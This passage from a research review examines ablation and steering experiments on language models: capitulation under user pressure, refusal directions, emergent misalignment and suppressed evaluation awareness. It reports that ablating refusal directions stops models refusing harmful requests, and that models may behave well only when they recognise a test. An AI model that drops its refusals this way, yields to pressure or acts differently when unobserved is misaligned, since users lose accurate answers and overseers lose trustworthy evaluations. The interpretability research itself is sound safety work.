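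Jiang also used nullspace projection, so some of the drops on the parity task may come from removing information other than the target. This is unlikely to explain most of the drops, because removing random subspaces had tiny effects. Repeating the test with LEACE would give a better estimate of how much it explains.

### What to put in place of the removed value

An ablation also has to replace the value it removes. The usual replacement is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. Mean ablation instead uses the average over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation copies the value from another prompt.

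*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average and the part that varies from prompt to prompt to explain how zero and mean ablation differ. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, while zero ablation also removes the average, so it can break a model that relies on that constant value even if the component carries no information about the prompt. The difference matters most in models whose averages are far from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the effects of the two ablations correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose average activations were close to zero, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often were not close to zero.

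*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three replacement values for the neurons that a Qwen model uses on language tasks. Accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points with the average value, 8.5 with zero, and 19.6 with the value from a contrasting prompt. A value from a contrasting prompt can do more damage because it may add evidence for the wrong answer as well as remove evidence for the right one.

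Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers. A dose of +1 is the component's normal value on the current prompt, −1 is its value on the paired prompt, and 0 is halfway between:

dose = (replacement value − midpoint) / (half the distance between the two values)

In the two-number example, the component along the refusal direction was 7.2 for the average refused request and 2.2 for the average answered one. The midpoint is 4.7 and half the distance is 2.5, so setting the component to zero gives a dose of (0 − 4.7)/2.5 = −1.88, well past the average answered request at −1. If refusals stop at a dose of 0, refusal depends on the signal that separates the two kinds of request, but if they stop only beyond −1, the edit has done more than remove that signal. A single ablation at −1.88 can't distinguish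 these cases.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later parts of the model may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured the score of the most likely next token, using 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often raised that token's score more than it had before, and later feed-forward layers, which normally reduced the score, reduced it less. In the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score, so McGrath and colleagues warned against treating a small ablation effect as proof that a component is unimportant.

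Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. They compared each head's contribution to the correct token's score with the change in that score after ablating the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

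Perhaps 30% of this compensation came from the model's rescaling step. Removing a head's output often makes the activation shorter, and rescaling then enlarges what is left. Setting a head's output to zero could even raise the correct token's score when the head had been supporting that token.

Ahmad and colleagues question whether the rest of the model changes what it does after an ablation. They propose that most of the compensation comes from counterweights, which already oppose the component in the intact model. When the component's signal goes away, so does the opposition. In both cases of the invented example below, the component adds 3 to the score of an answer.

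| Arrangement | Component | Other part | Total before | Total after ablating the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | +3 | 0, or +2.1 once the component is gone | 3 | 2.1 |
| Counterweight | +3 | −2.1, or 0 once the component is gone | 0.9 | 0 |

Ablation lowers the total by only 0.9 in both cases, although the component contributes 3. If there is a backup, this small drop understates the component's role, because the component normally produces the whole total and the backup replaces most of it after ablation. The small drop is accurate with a counterweight, because the intact model was already cancelling most of the component's contribution.

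Ahmad and colleagues tested whether later units act as backups or counterweights. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. A backup that switches on when the signal fails would respond suddenly at some dose, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the dose. Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly in proportion within the natural range, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between.

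This is good evidence that counterweights exist, but it doesn't show that they explain most self-repair. The researchers chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", and tested only one kind of question. They did find the same pattern in GPT-2 on a different task, where seven of ten attention heads responded in proportion and all seven were counterweights. Their work may also explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda found, since an ordinary ablation gives each prompt a different dose.

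Ablating a direction at every layer stops later layers from writing it back, but they can still carry the same information in another direction. If a behaviour survives the ablation, training a new probe at later layers would show whether the information has survived too.

### A direction for giving in to pressure

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* tests a direction before ablating it, which makes a failure easier to interpret. It studies a form of sycophancy in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then changes its answer because the user objects. The researchers put 568 trivia questions to five Qwen and three Llama models. The objections expressed simple doubt, cited an authority, showed distress or appealed to other people's opinions, with five wordings of each kind. They counted a flip when the model replaced a correct answer with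 a wrong one, and a hold when it kept the correct answer.

They computed the direction from questions on which a model sometimes flipped and sometimes held. For each question, they subtracted the average activation before the model held from the average before it flipped, then averaged these differences over the questions. Comparing activations within each question prevents the direction from simply separating hard questions from easy ones.

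The researchers required each direction to pass two tests on questions they hadn't used to compute it. Both tests used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip has a larger component along the direction than a randomly chosen hold. The AUROC had to be at least 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. It also had to be at least two standard deviations above the average for directions computed after shuffling the flip and hold labels within each question.

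Only the three largest models passed: Qwen 7B (0.778), Qwen 14B (0.720) and Llama 8B (0.710). A positive control used the same procedure to find a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. That direction scored 1.000 in all eight models, so the procedure can find a direction when a strong one exists.

They then ablated the direction at every layer in three models and tested them on new questions.

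| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before ablation | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B (failed the tests) | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Ablating the direction reduced flips in Qwen 7B by about a quarter. Withdrawn or unclear answers also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so they don't explain the reduction. The direction therefore contributes to flipping in that model, but about three-quarters of the flips don't depend on it.

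The researchers conclude that directions with a higher AUROC matter more to behaviour. Three models are too few to establish this, and the result for Qwen 1.5B is less clear than they suggest. Its confidence interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect. The Llama result is stronger evidence of a difference because its interval excludes a reduction of that size.

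Qwen 1.5B was the negative control because its direction had failed the tests. But it is a smaller model and may respond differently to a general disturbance, so ablating a rejected or label-shuffled direction in Qwen 7B would have been a better comparison.

The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objections. Each model saw only one objection of each kind per question, so every comparison between a flip and a hold also compared two kinds of objection. To check this, the researchers computed a separate direction for each kind of objection. In Qwen 7B, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, so the directions have something in common, but some overlap very little.

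The study also describes five measurement hazards, two of which directly affect small ablation effects. Running the model at lower numerical precision changed 10% to 12% of the labels, so the researchers used full precision throughout. The software needed for ablation made Llama 8B fall into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in the ordinary software. The loops were equally common with and without ablation, so they shouldn't bias the comparison, but the Llama result describes a model that wasn't working normally.

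Scoring and wording caused two more problems. In Qwen 1.5B, simple doubt seemed more effective than distress when the researchers counted only flips, but less effective when they also counted answers that the model withdrew without giving another. The second difference could easily be due to chance. Many of these apparent withdrawals were objections to the user's premise. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. Wordings that didn't ask the model to reconsider produced withdrawals in 25% to 30% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the original wording.

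The last problem arose when the researchers searched individual attention heads for the same signal. Shuffling the labels sometimes gave a head an extreme score by chance, which pushed that head's two-standard-deviation threshold too high. The best head in Qwen 7B scored 0.840, which was above the 0.821 threshold that accounted for searching all 784 heads but below the head's own threshold of 0.924.

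The researchers haven't yet ablated the direction in Qwen 14B, where they expect no effect because its AUROC is 0.720. They also haven't added it to any model. If the direction carries a tendency to give in, adding it should make a model flip more often.

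## Studies that run both tests on the same behaviour

A few studies have both added and removed directions for the same behaviour, most often refusal, and the two tests don't always support the same conclusion. By contrast, the researchers who found the capitulation direction ablated it but didn't add it, and Sofroniew and colleagues added and subtracted their emotion vectors but didn't ablate them.

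### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and stopped it from refusing harmful ones when removed. They inferred that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

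The result held in 13 models, so it is very unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. But the two tests don't justify the word "single", because they show that a direction can control refusal without ruling out that another could too. The tests also covered only refusals of harmful requests. Models decline other requests because part of the request is missing, they lack the ability, or the question assumes that they have a body.

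Arditi and colleagues counted refusals partly by searching for typical refusal phrases, so a direction that only removed the apology from a refusal would score well. The problem is moderate. In a later check on 401 responses that three human annotators had labelled unanimously, phrase matching agreed with the humans 90% of the time and a trained classifier 96%.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made that check in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where they asked whether all refusals use the same direction. They assembled 11 sets of prompts. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four concern other reasons to decline: incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, tasks the model can't do, and questions that treat the model as human. The last set comes from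 a test of over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests.

For each set, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in means between its prompts and harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, though some were much higher (0.92 for hate speech and crime) and a few were close to zero. When the researchers recomputed a direction from a fresh sample of the same kind of prompt, its cosine with the original was usually above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between directions. The topic of the prompts might explain some of them.

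Joad and colleagues then added each direction while three models responded to 200 prompts, half of which the models should have refused. With any of the directions added at the strength used in the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The Llama and Qwen models mostly did the same. Judging by these rates alone, all 11 directions have the same effect.

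The wording of the refusals did vary with the direction used. When the researchers added the direction from questions that treat the model as human, Gemma's refusals always cited what it is or what it can't do. With the direction from incomplete requests, it usually replied that it didn't understand. With the direction from inappropriate topics, it always cited harm or ethics. This pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama and Qwen, the "human" direction most often led to refusals on safety grounds.

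Removal gave different results. The researchers ablated one direction computed from safety prompts and tested the models on 47 prompts of each kind, all of which Gemma had refused before the edit. For eight of the kinds, the table shows the share of prompts that each model still refused after the edit.

| Kind of prompt | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
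| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| General safety concerns | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Treats the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete request | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Task the model can't do | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Most of the non-safety figures lie between roughly 0.3 and 0.5, and Joad and colleagues conclude that these refusals depend on something besides the safety direction. The Gemma column supports this conclusion. But Gemma had refused all of these prompts before the ablation, so the ablation stopped more than half of its non-safety refusals as well. A direction computed only from safety prompts therefore evidently contributes to refusals that have nothing to do with safety.

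The Llama and Qwen columns are harder to interpret because the researchers chose the prompts based on what Gemma refused. Llama and Qwen may have answered some of them without any edit, so the table shows how many refusals remained after the ablation but not how many it stopped. Llama's results also don't separate safety refusals from other refusals very clearly, since it still refused 43% of the general safety prompts.

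### Why addition hid the differences

A ceiling effect partly explains the similar scores. If steering makes a model refuse nearly everything, every direction that can do this will score nearly the same. The directions differ in how strongly they must be applied to have this effect, but the main comparison used a strength at which that difference no longer showed. At a weaker strength, Gemma's over-refusal rate ranged from 47% with the direction from incomplete requests to 100% with several of the safety directions.

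The other part is geometry. In the two-number example, the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that whether later layers produce a refusal depends only on the activation's component along r. A harmful request adds (3, 4) to the activation, which is 5 units along r. Suppose also that a researcher has a somewhat different direction, u = (1, 0), whose cosine with r is 0.6.

Adding 10 units of u raises the component along r by 6, which is more than the harmful request does. The model refuses, and u looks sufficient. Ablating u turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), whose component along r is 3.2, so 64% of the signal is still there and the model may well go on refusing. In general, if the signal lies along r and the cosine between the two directions is c, then

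share of the signal left after ablating u = 1 − c²

Ablating a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction leaves 75% of the true direction's squared length, and a cosine of 0.9 still leaves 19%. When steering, a researcher can compensate for a poorly aligned direction by increasing the strength, but ablation has no strength setting and removes only the component along the chosen direction.

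Another experiment by Joad and colleagues fits this account. They pooled prompts of all 11 kinds and ablated each of the 11 directions in turn. In Gemma, ablating the direction from requests for help with crimes stopped 14% of the refusals, and ablating any of the other ten stopped no more than about 3%. Removing a single direction therefore usually made little difference, although any of the 11 could make Gemma refuse almost everything.

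One of the ten was a safety direction, which is odd because a safety direction had stopped nearly all of Gemma's refusals of crime and hate-speech prompts in the earlier experiment. The two experiments probably computed their directions from different safety prompts. If so, the choice of prompts matters far more for ablation than for addition, and a failed ablation of one safety direction is weak evidence about whether the model needs another. The directions that had no effect are unusually good matched controls for the one that worked, because they were computed in the same way and capture real differences between prompts.

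Joad and colleagues argue that the 11 kinds of refusal share a common core. They report that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 stopped 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models. However, their appendix lists those figures under other selections of prompts, and gives averages of 35% to 46% for the plain mixture. In Gemma, the plain mixture's direction still stopped far more refusals than the direction from any single kind (46% against 14%). In Llama and Qwen, the direction from at least one single kind did as well or better, so the evidence for a shared core comes mainly from Gemma.

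They also looked for the core with a sparse autoencoder. For each kind of refusal, they ranked its 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. This overlap may be inflated. Only a small fraction of an autoencoder's features are active on any one token, so lists this long could include many features that were never active on either set of prompts. Those features would tie at zero, and software that breaks ties in a fixed order would put the same ones on every list. A steering test is more convincing. Pushing along the average of ten top features raised refusal and over-refusal together for every kind of refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect.

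Joad and colleagues say they use these edits to test whether the directions are relevant to refusal, not to establish causal mediation. Their results rule out the simplest version of the 2024 account, in which removing one direction removes every refusal. It is less certain whether non-safety refusals have a separate mechanism. Finding a direction whose removal stops non-safety refusals but leaves other refusals in place would help show that they do. In Gemma, none of the four non-safety directions stopped even 5% of the non-safety refusals in the pooled test.

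### Harmful requests and questions about the model

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, appear to have found that missing half, also in Gemma 2 9B. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as a request to reveal its system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts). They used a sparse autoencoder to set 250 features to zero, rather than ablating one direction. One group of features was more active on harmful requests than on ordinary questions, and the other was more active on questions about the model. They counted refusals by searching for typical phrases.

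| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Remove features for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Remove features for questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

This is a double dissociation, like the one in the two patients with different losses of motion perception, so damage to one shared resource can't explain it. Removing random features did not change the rates. The samples are small, with about 20 prompts of each kind, so the drop to 55% means about nine replies changed.

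Khindkar and Povarova then scored the same outputs another way, using a language model to sort them into refusals, deflections (which change the subject or avoid the question without refusing outright) and other replies.

| Prompts and edit | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no edit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful, matching features removed | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| About the model, no edit | 65% | 35% | 0% |
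| About the model, matching features removed | 40% | 50% | 10% |

By this count, removing the features for questions about the model mostly turned refusals into deflections. Only 10% of the replies stopped being either a refusal or a deflection, although the phrase count had fallen by 65 points. The judge also rated how far each reply complied, from 0 to 5. The average rose by 0.20 for questions about the model (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.55) and by 0.85 for harmful requests (0.30 to 1.50).

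The edit to harmful requests therefore changed what the model would do, while the other edit seems mainly to have changed how it declined. Because only one of the two effects is clearly established, the results support only a single dissociation, which a shared mechanism could also produce. They still show a double dissociation in phrasing, which is a real finding about the features but not the one a reader would take from the first table.

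Questions about a model's hidden instructions are also an awkward test of compliance, because a model that has none can't reveal any. One of Gemma's unedited replies was that it doesn't have them "in the way a program might". An honest answer like this is hard to tell from a deflection, so even the second scoring method may not measure compliance.

Adding the features had a much weaker effect than in the other refusal studies. Khindkar and Povarova gave the model 50 ordinary questions while holding the features at their average values for harmful requests. The model refused 8 of them, in one case saying that learning Spanish was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". When they instead used the features for questions about the model, it refused 7. Random features of matched size produced no refusals in 150 trials, so the effect is specific to the chosen features, but those features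 were sufficient for a refusal only about 15% of the time.

The difference in steering strength may explain this. Joad and colleagues increased the strength until the model refused nearly everything, whereas Khindkar and Povarova kept each feature at a value that real prompts produce. Near those values, the features make a refusal somewhat more likely, but whatever else normally happens in the model on a harmful request apparently matters too.

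In their last experiment, they kept the decision to refuse roughly fixed and measured only the style. They added the difference between harmful and ordinary prompts while the model answered ten questions about itself. At its natural size, the difference raised the frequency of words and phrases typical of safety refusals from 2.6 to 7.1 per 100 tokens, and at twice that size it raised the frequency to 10.4. Random directions gave between 1.1 and 2.2. The model still refused more than 80% of the time. Some of the increase is formulaic, because the list of phrases includes "I cannot provide". But a refusal rate alone is still a poor measure of what a direction does, since an edit can quadruple the frequency of these words and phrases and leave the rate almost unchanged.

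### Clarifying questions instead of answers

In Jalal-Kamali's experiment on Llama 3.3, both tests used the same direction and had large effects. Ablating that direction more than halved the number of derails, where the model asks a clarifying question instead of answering, while ablating a random direction barely changed it.

Jalal-Kamali also reports how many individual prompts changed, which is enough to calculate Pearl's probabilities without assuming that no prompt flips the wrong way. On one half of the prompts, 14 of the 21 derails stopped and 2 new ones appeared. On the other half, 18 of the 23 stopped and no new ones appeared. The probability of necessity under this ablation is therefore 14/21, or 0.67, on one half and 18/23, or 0.78, on the other.

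For addition, 20 of the 50 test prompts led to a derail without a push, and 43 did with the strongest push. At least 23 of the 30 prompts that had received an answer must therefore have switched to a derail, so the probability of sufficiency at that strength is at least 0.77. A push a quarter as strong raised the derail rate only from 40% to 50%, and a push half as strong raised it to 60%.

The direction is fairly stable. Jalal-Kamali computed it separately on each half of the prompts, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.82. By the formula above, if one version were exactly right, ablating the other would leave about a third of the signal (1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33). Some of the derails that survived could therefore reflect an imprecise estimate from 50 prompts, though others could come from a separate route.

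It is less clear what the direction represents. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe to predict derails from Llama's activations before it began its reply, and the probe reached 87% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A probe trained on a much smaller Llama model, which had written none of the replies, still reached 72%. That second probe can only have used properties of the prompts, such as how ambiguous they are. The direction in the large model may therefore partly represent that the request is unclear, with the decision to ask a question coming later. Adding and ablating a direction for either the ambiguity or the decision would give the results that Jalal-Kamali found.

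### Emergent misalignment

The same questions arise for a behaviour that researchers create on purpose. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after further training on code with deliberate security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment. Other narrow training sets, such as bad medical advice, have the same effect.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a direction as the difference in means between a model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original, aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it in several misaligned models made them more aligned. The design is close to that of the refusal experiments, except that the two tests used models with different weights. The addition result shows that the aligned model can already respond to the direction, and the ablation result shows that the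 retrained models depend on it.

OpenAI researchers tested addition in the same way but used negative steering instead of ablation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and selected 1,000 that became more active after harmful training. They added each one to GPT-4o, at a strength low enough that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The one with the largest effect is a feature they call "toxic persona", because it is most active on text by morally questionable characters.

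The researchers chose the ten features for their effect on GPT-4o, so that effect is not independent evidence. Subtracting the features in the misaligned models is a better test, and it reduced misalignment. But subtraction can push a feature below its level in the original GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show how much misalignment would remain if the feature only returned to that level.

Without steering, the feature's activity separated every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined from every aligned one, which supports a role for the feature. But its activity also rose in models that scored 0% on the misalignment test, including one they had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The increase in those models was evidently not enough to cause the behaviour, at least on the 44 test prompts.

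The ten features also had different effects. Adding the "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, while adding a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy. No misaligned model showed the same pattern of bad behaviour that any single feature produced, so the models probably rely on a combination. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly their original rates.

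Soligo and colleagues had also argued that different training sets lead to nearly the same direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with a wider range of data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but the cosine between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Format seems to matter as much as content, since rewriting the medical advice as code in a Qwen model reduced the cosine with the original medical direction to 0.46.

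They then ablated two directions in the Olmo model that had learned from bad medical advice.

| Direction ablated | Misaligned and coherent answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own direction | 1.30% |
| The direction from the model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Ablating the model's own direction removed about 70% of the misaligned answers, but ablating the other direction more than tripled them. The two directions are therefore not interchangeable. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should study emergent misalignment in relation to its training data, not as one phenomenon with one direction. That seems right for these two data sets, and it is compatible with the earlier result, because the data sets that gave similar directions all consisted of advice.

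The third row also raises a doubt about the second. Removing a direction almost perpendicular to the model's own changed the rate by nearly 11 percentage points. That direction may carry something that normally suppresses misalignment, or this model may be sensitive to losing any large component. Li and colleagues report no result for removing a random direction in this comparison, so it is difficult to say how much of the 3-point fall in the second row is specific to misalignment.

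Other recent papers give similar reasons for caution about the directions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a difference in means from 50 pairs of answers, and warns that it may also encode the content or style of the answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely due to response length in the training data. If length can influence the behaviour this much, a direction computed from misaligned and aligned answers could easily encode it too.

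### The results side by side

| Behaviour and study | Addition | Removal | Controls | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests (Arditi and colleagues) | Models refuse harmless requests | Ablation stops refusals of harmful requests | Repeated in 13 models | One direction can control this kind of refusal; others might too |
| Eleven kinds of refusal (Joad and colleagues) | Every direction makes Gemma refuse nearly everything | Ablating a safety direction leaves 34% to 45% of Gemma's non-safety refusals | Random features for addition; directions from other kinds of refusal for ablation | The safety direction contributes to all kinds but doesn't account for all refusals |
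| Refusal of harmful requests (Khindkar and Povarova) | 8 of 50 ordinary questions refused | Refusals fall from 100% to 55% by phrases, or to 70% by a judge | Random features: 0 of 150 refused; no change on removal | The features contribute to refusing; at natural values they are rarely sufficient |
| Refusal of questions about the model (Khindkar and Povarova) | 7 of 50 ordinary questions refused | Refusals fall from 100% to 35% by phrases, but 90% of replies still refuse or deflect | As above | The features affect how the model declines; an effect on whether it declines is uncertain |
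| Derails (Jalal-Kamali) | 40% to 86% | 21 to 9 of 50, and 23 to 5 of 50 | Random ablation: 19 and 23 of 50 | The direction contributes to most derails; it may represent an unclear request |
| Emergent misalignment (Soligo and colleagues) | The aligned model becomes misaligned | Ablation makes misaligned models more aligned | Several misaligned models | One direction matters across similar training sets |
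| Emergent misalignment (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o becomes misaligned | Subtraction reduces misalignment; no ablation | Limit on incoherent answers; comparison of ten features | The features can raise or lower misalignment; necessity is untested |
| Emergent misalignment (Li and colleagues) | Not part of the comparison | 4.48% to 1.30% with the model's own direction | Direction from another training set: 15.28% | Directions from different kinds of training data are not interchangeable |

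## Tracing the path from the edit to the behaviour

A direction can pass both the sufficiency and necessity tests while we still don't know how the edit changes the behaviour. Jalal-Kamali's direction, for example, had large effects in both tests, but it may represent either an unclear request or the decision to ask about it. To tell such possibilities apart, a researcher has to use mediation analysis, which means measuring something that happens between the edit and the behaviour.

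### Direct and indirect effects

In the earlier example of a cause X that affects refusal both directly and through a later step, the total effect was a + bc. Here X is the edit and the later step is the intermediate, M. The direct effect, a, covers every route that avoids M. The indirect effect, bc, is the effect of X on M (b) times the effect of M on the behaviour (c). The share of the effect that M mediates is

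bc / (a + bc)

With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1.5, the indirect effect through M is bc = 3 and the total effect is a + bc = 4, so M mediates 75% of the total. If a is −1 instead, the total is 2 and M's share is 150%. The percentage is therefore easy to interpret only when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign.

A researcher measures the direct effect by making the edit while holding M at its unedited value, and the indirect effect by leaving out the edit and setting M to its value from the edited run. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) apply the same terms to activation patching. The total effect is the change in output when the whole input is replaced, and the indirect effect through one place in the network is the change when only the activations at that place are replaced.

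### Steering against evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety test and still behave badly with real users. Developers therefore try to suppress this recognition and check whether the model still behaves well.

Hua and colleagues tried this on a model whose behaviour they had deliberately tied to evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model learned to write Python type hints, which label the kind of data a piece of code expects, during evaluations but not in deployment. It also learned to treat any conversation with a fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. Steering it towards deployment reduced the evaluation behaviour. One version of the steering vector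 came from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:".

It is fairly safe to infer that the vector changed the use of type hints by lowering the model's awareness of being tested, because training had tied type hints to evaluation and prompts like these contain nothing about code. The same inference is less safe for refusal. If a steered model refuses fewer harmful requests, its refusals may depend partly on recognising tests, or the vector could have lowered them by overlapping with the refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors for traits such as openness changed how often models complied with harmful requests, largely through this kind of overlap, and that removing the overlap reduced the change.

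The vector may not track awareness very well either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from the same 16 pairs in six models. Steering towards evaluation increased mentions of tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Without steering, however, the direction barely predicted which replies would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no better than for random directions. Because mentions were rare, these correlations understate how well the direction predicts them. Only about 5% of replies from Qwen3 32B scored above zero, so even a perfect predictor would have reached a correlation of only about 0.39.

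A model's output is also an unreliable guide to what it recognises. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned evaluation in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Evidence on whether such mentions affect behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which inserting or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

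### Fixing the neurons behind the mentions

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested the inference by editing individual neurons. A neuron here is one number inside a layer's feed-forward part. The layer multiplies the neuron's fixed output vector by the neuron's current value and adds the result to the residual stream.

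The researchers used a language model to find sentences in a model's reasoning that expressed suspicion of a test. For each neuron, they compared its average value on those sentences with its average on the rest of the same reasoning. They then fixed the neurons with the largest standardised differences at their respective averages for the rest of the reasoning, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. This is a kind of mean ablation that uses text that doesn't mention tests as the reference.

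Fixing 5,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, cut stated awareness to at most 1.4%, from starting rates between 12.6% and 51.8%. This held for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and for three training stages of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. Accuracy on science, mathematics and instruction-following questions did not fall much.

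Both edits also made QwQ-32B refuse less on AgentHarm, which gives a model harmful tasks and the tools to carry them out. Steering with Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs lowered refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%, but stated awareness only from 14.0% to 11.0%. Fixing 10,000 neurons lowered refusals to 22.3% and stated awareness to 1.5%. If the model refused because it had mentioned a test, the two edits should not have lowered refusals by such similar amounts.

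Feng and colleagues then looked at questions where the model mentioned no test before or after the edit. There were about 400 of these in each of three runs on SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 0.565 to 0.464, compared with 0.545 for random neurons. The edit had no mentions of a test to remove here, so their removal can't explain the fall. Fixing only 1,000 neurons left the refusal rate almost unchanged.

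Another experiment held the mention fixed. The researchers took 108 replies that had mentioned a test, kept the text up to the end of the first such sentence, and edited only what followed. Refusals fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. This is some evidence against a direct effect, although a ceiling effect may have hidden one, since 95.6% of the unedited continuations were refusals.

### Three routes to fewer refusals

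Fixing the neurons could lower refusals by removing mentions of a test from the reasoning, which the model reads as it writes its answer. It could also weaken awareness that the model doesn't state, or reduce what the neurons add along the refusal direction. To isolate this direct contribution to refusal, Feng and colleagues designed an edit that preserves it. If the original edit changes a layer's output by Δ, and r is the refusal direction at that layer, the new edit changes the output by

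Δ − (Δ·r)r

In the two-number example, r is (0.6, 0.8). If Δ is (−3, 1), its component along r is −1, so the original edit weakens the refusal signal by 1. The new edit adds (0.6, 0.8) back, which leaves a change of (−2.4, 1.8) with no component along r.

On SorryBench, QwQ-32B refused 59.7% of requests without an edit, 54.0% with 10,000 neurons fixed, and 57.3% when the edit preserved the refusal component. The 3.3-point difference between the last two figures is the effect of the direct write to the refusal direction. The researchers divided the other 2.4 points of the fall according to whether the unedited reply had mentioned a test. The table gives each route's share of the fall, with 95% intervals in brackets.

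| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals | Missing text | Unstated awareness and other changes | Direct write to refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

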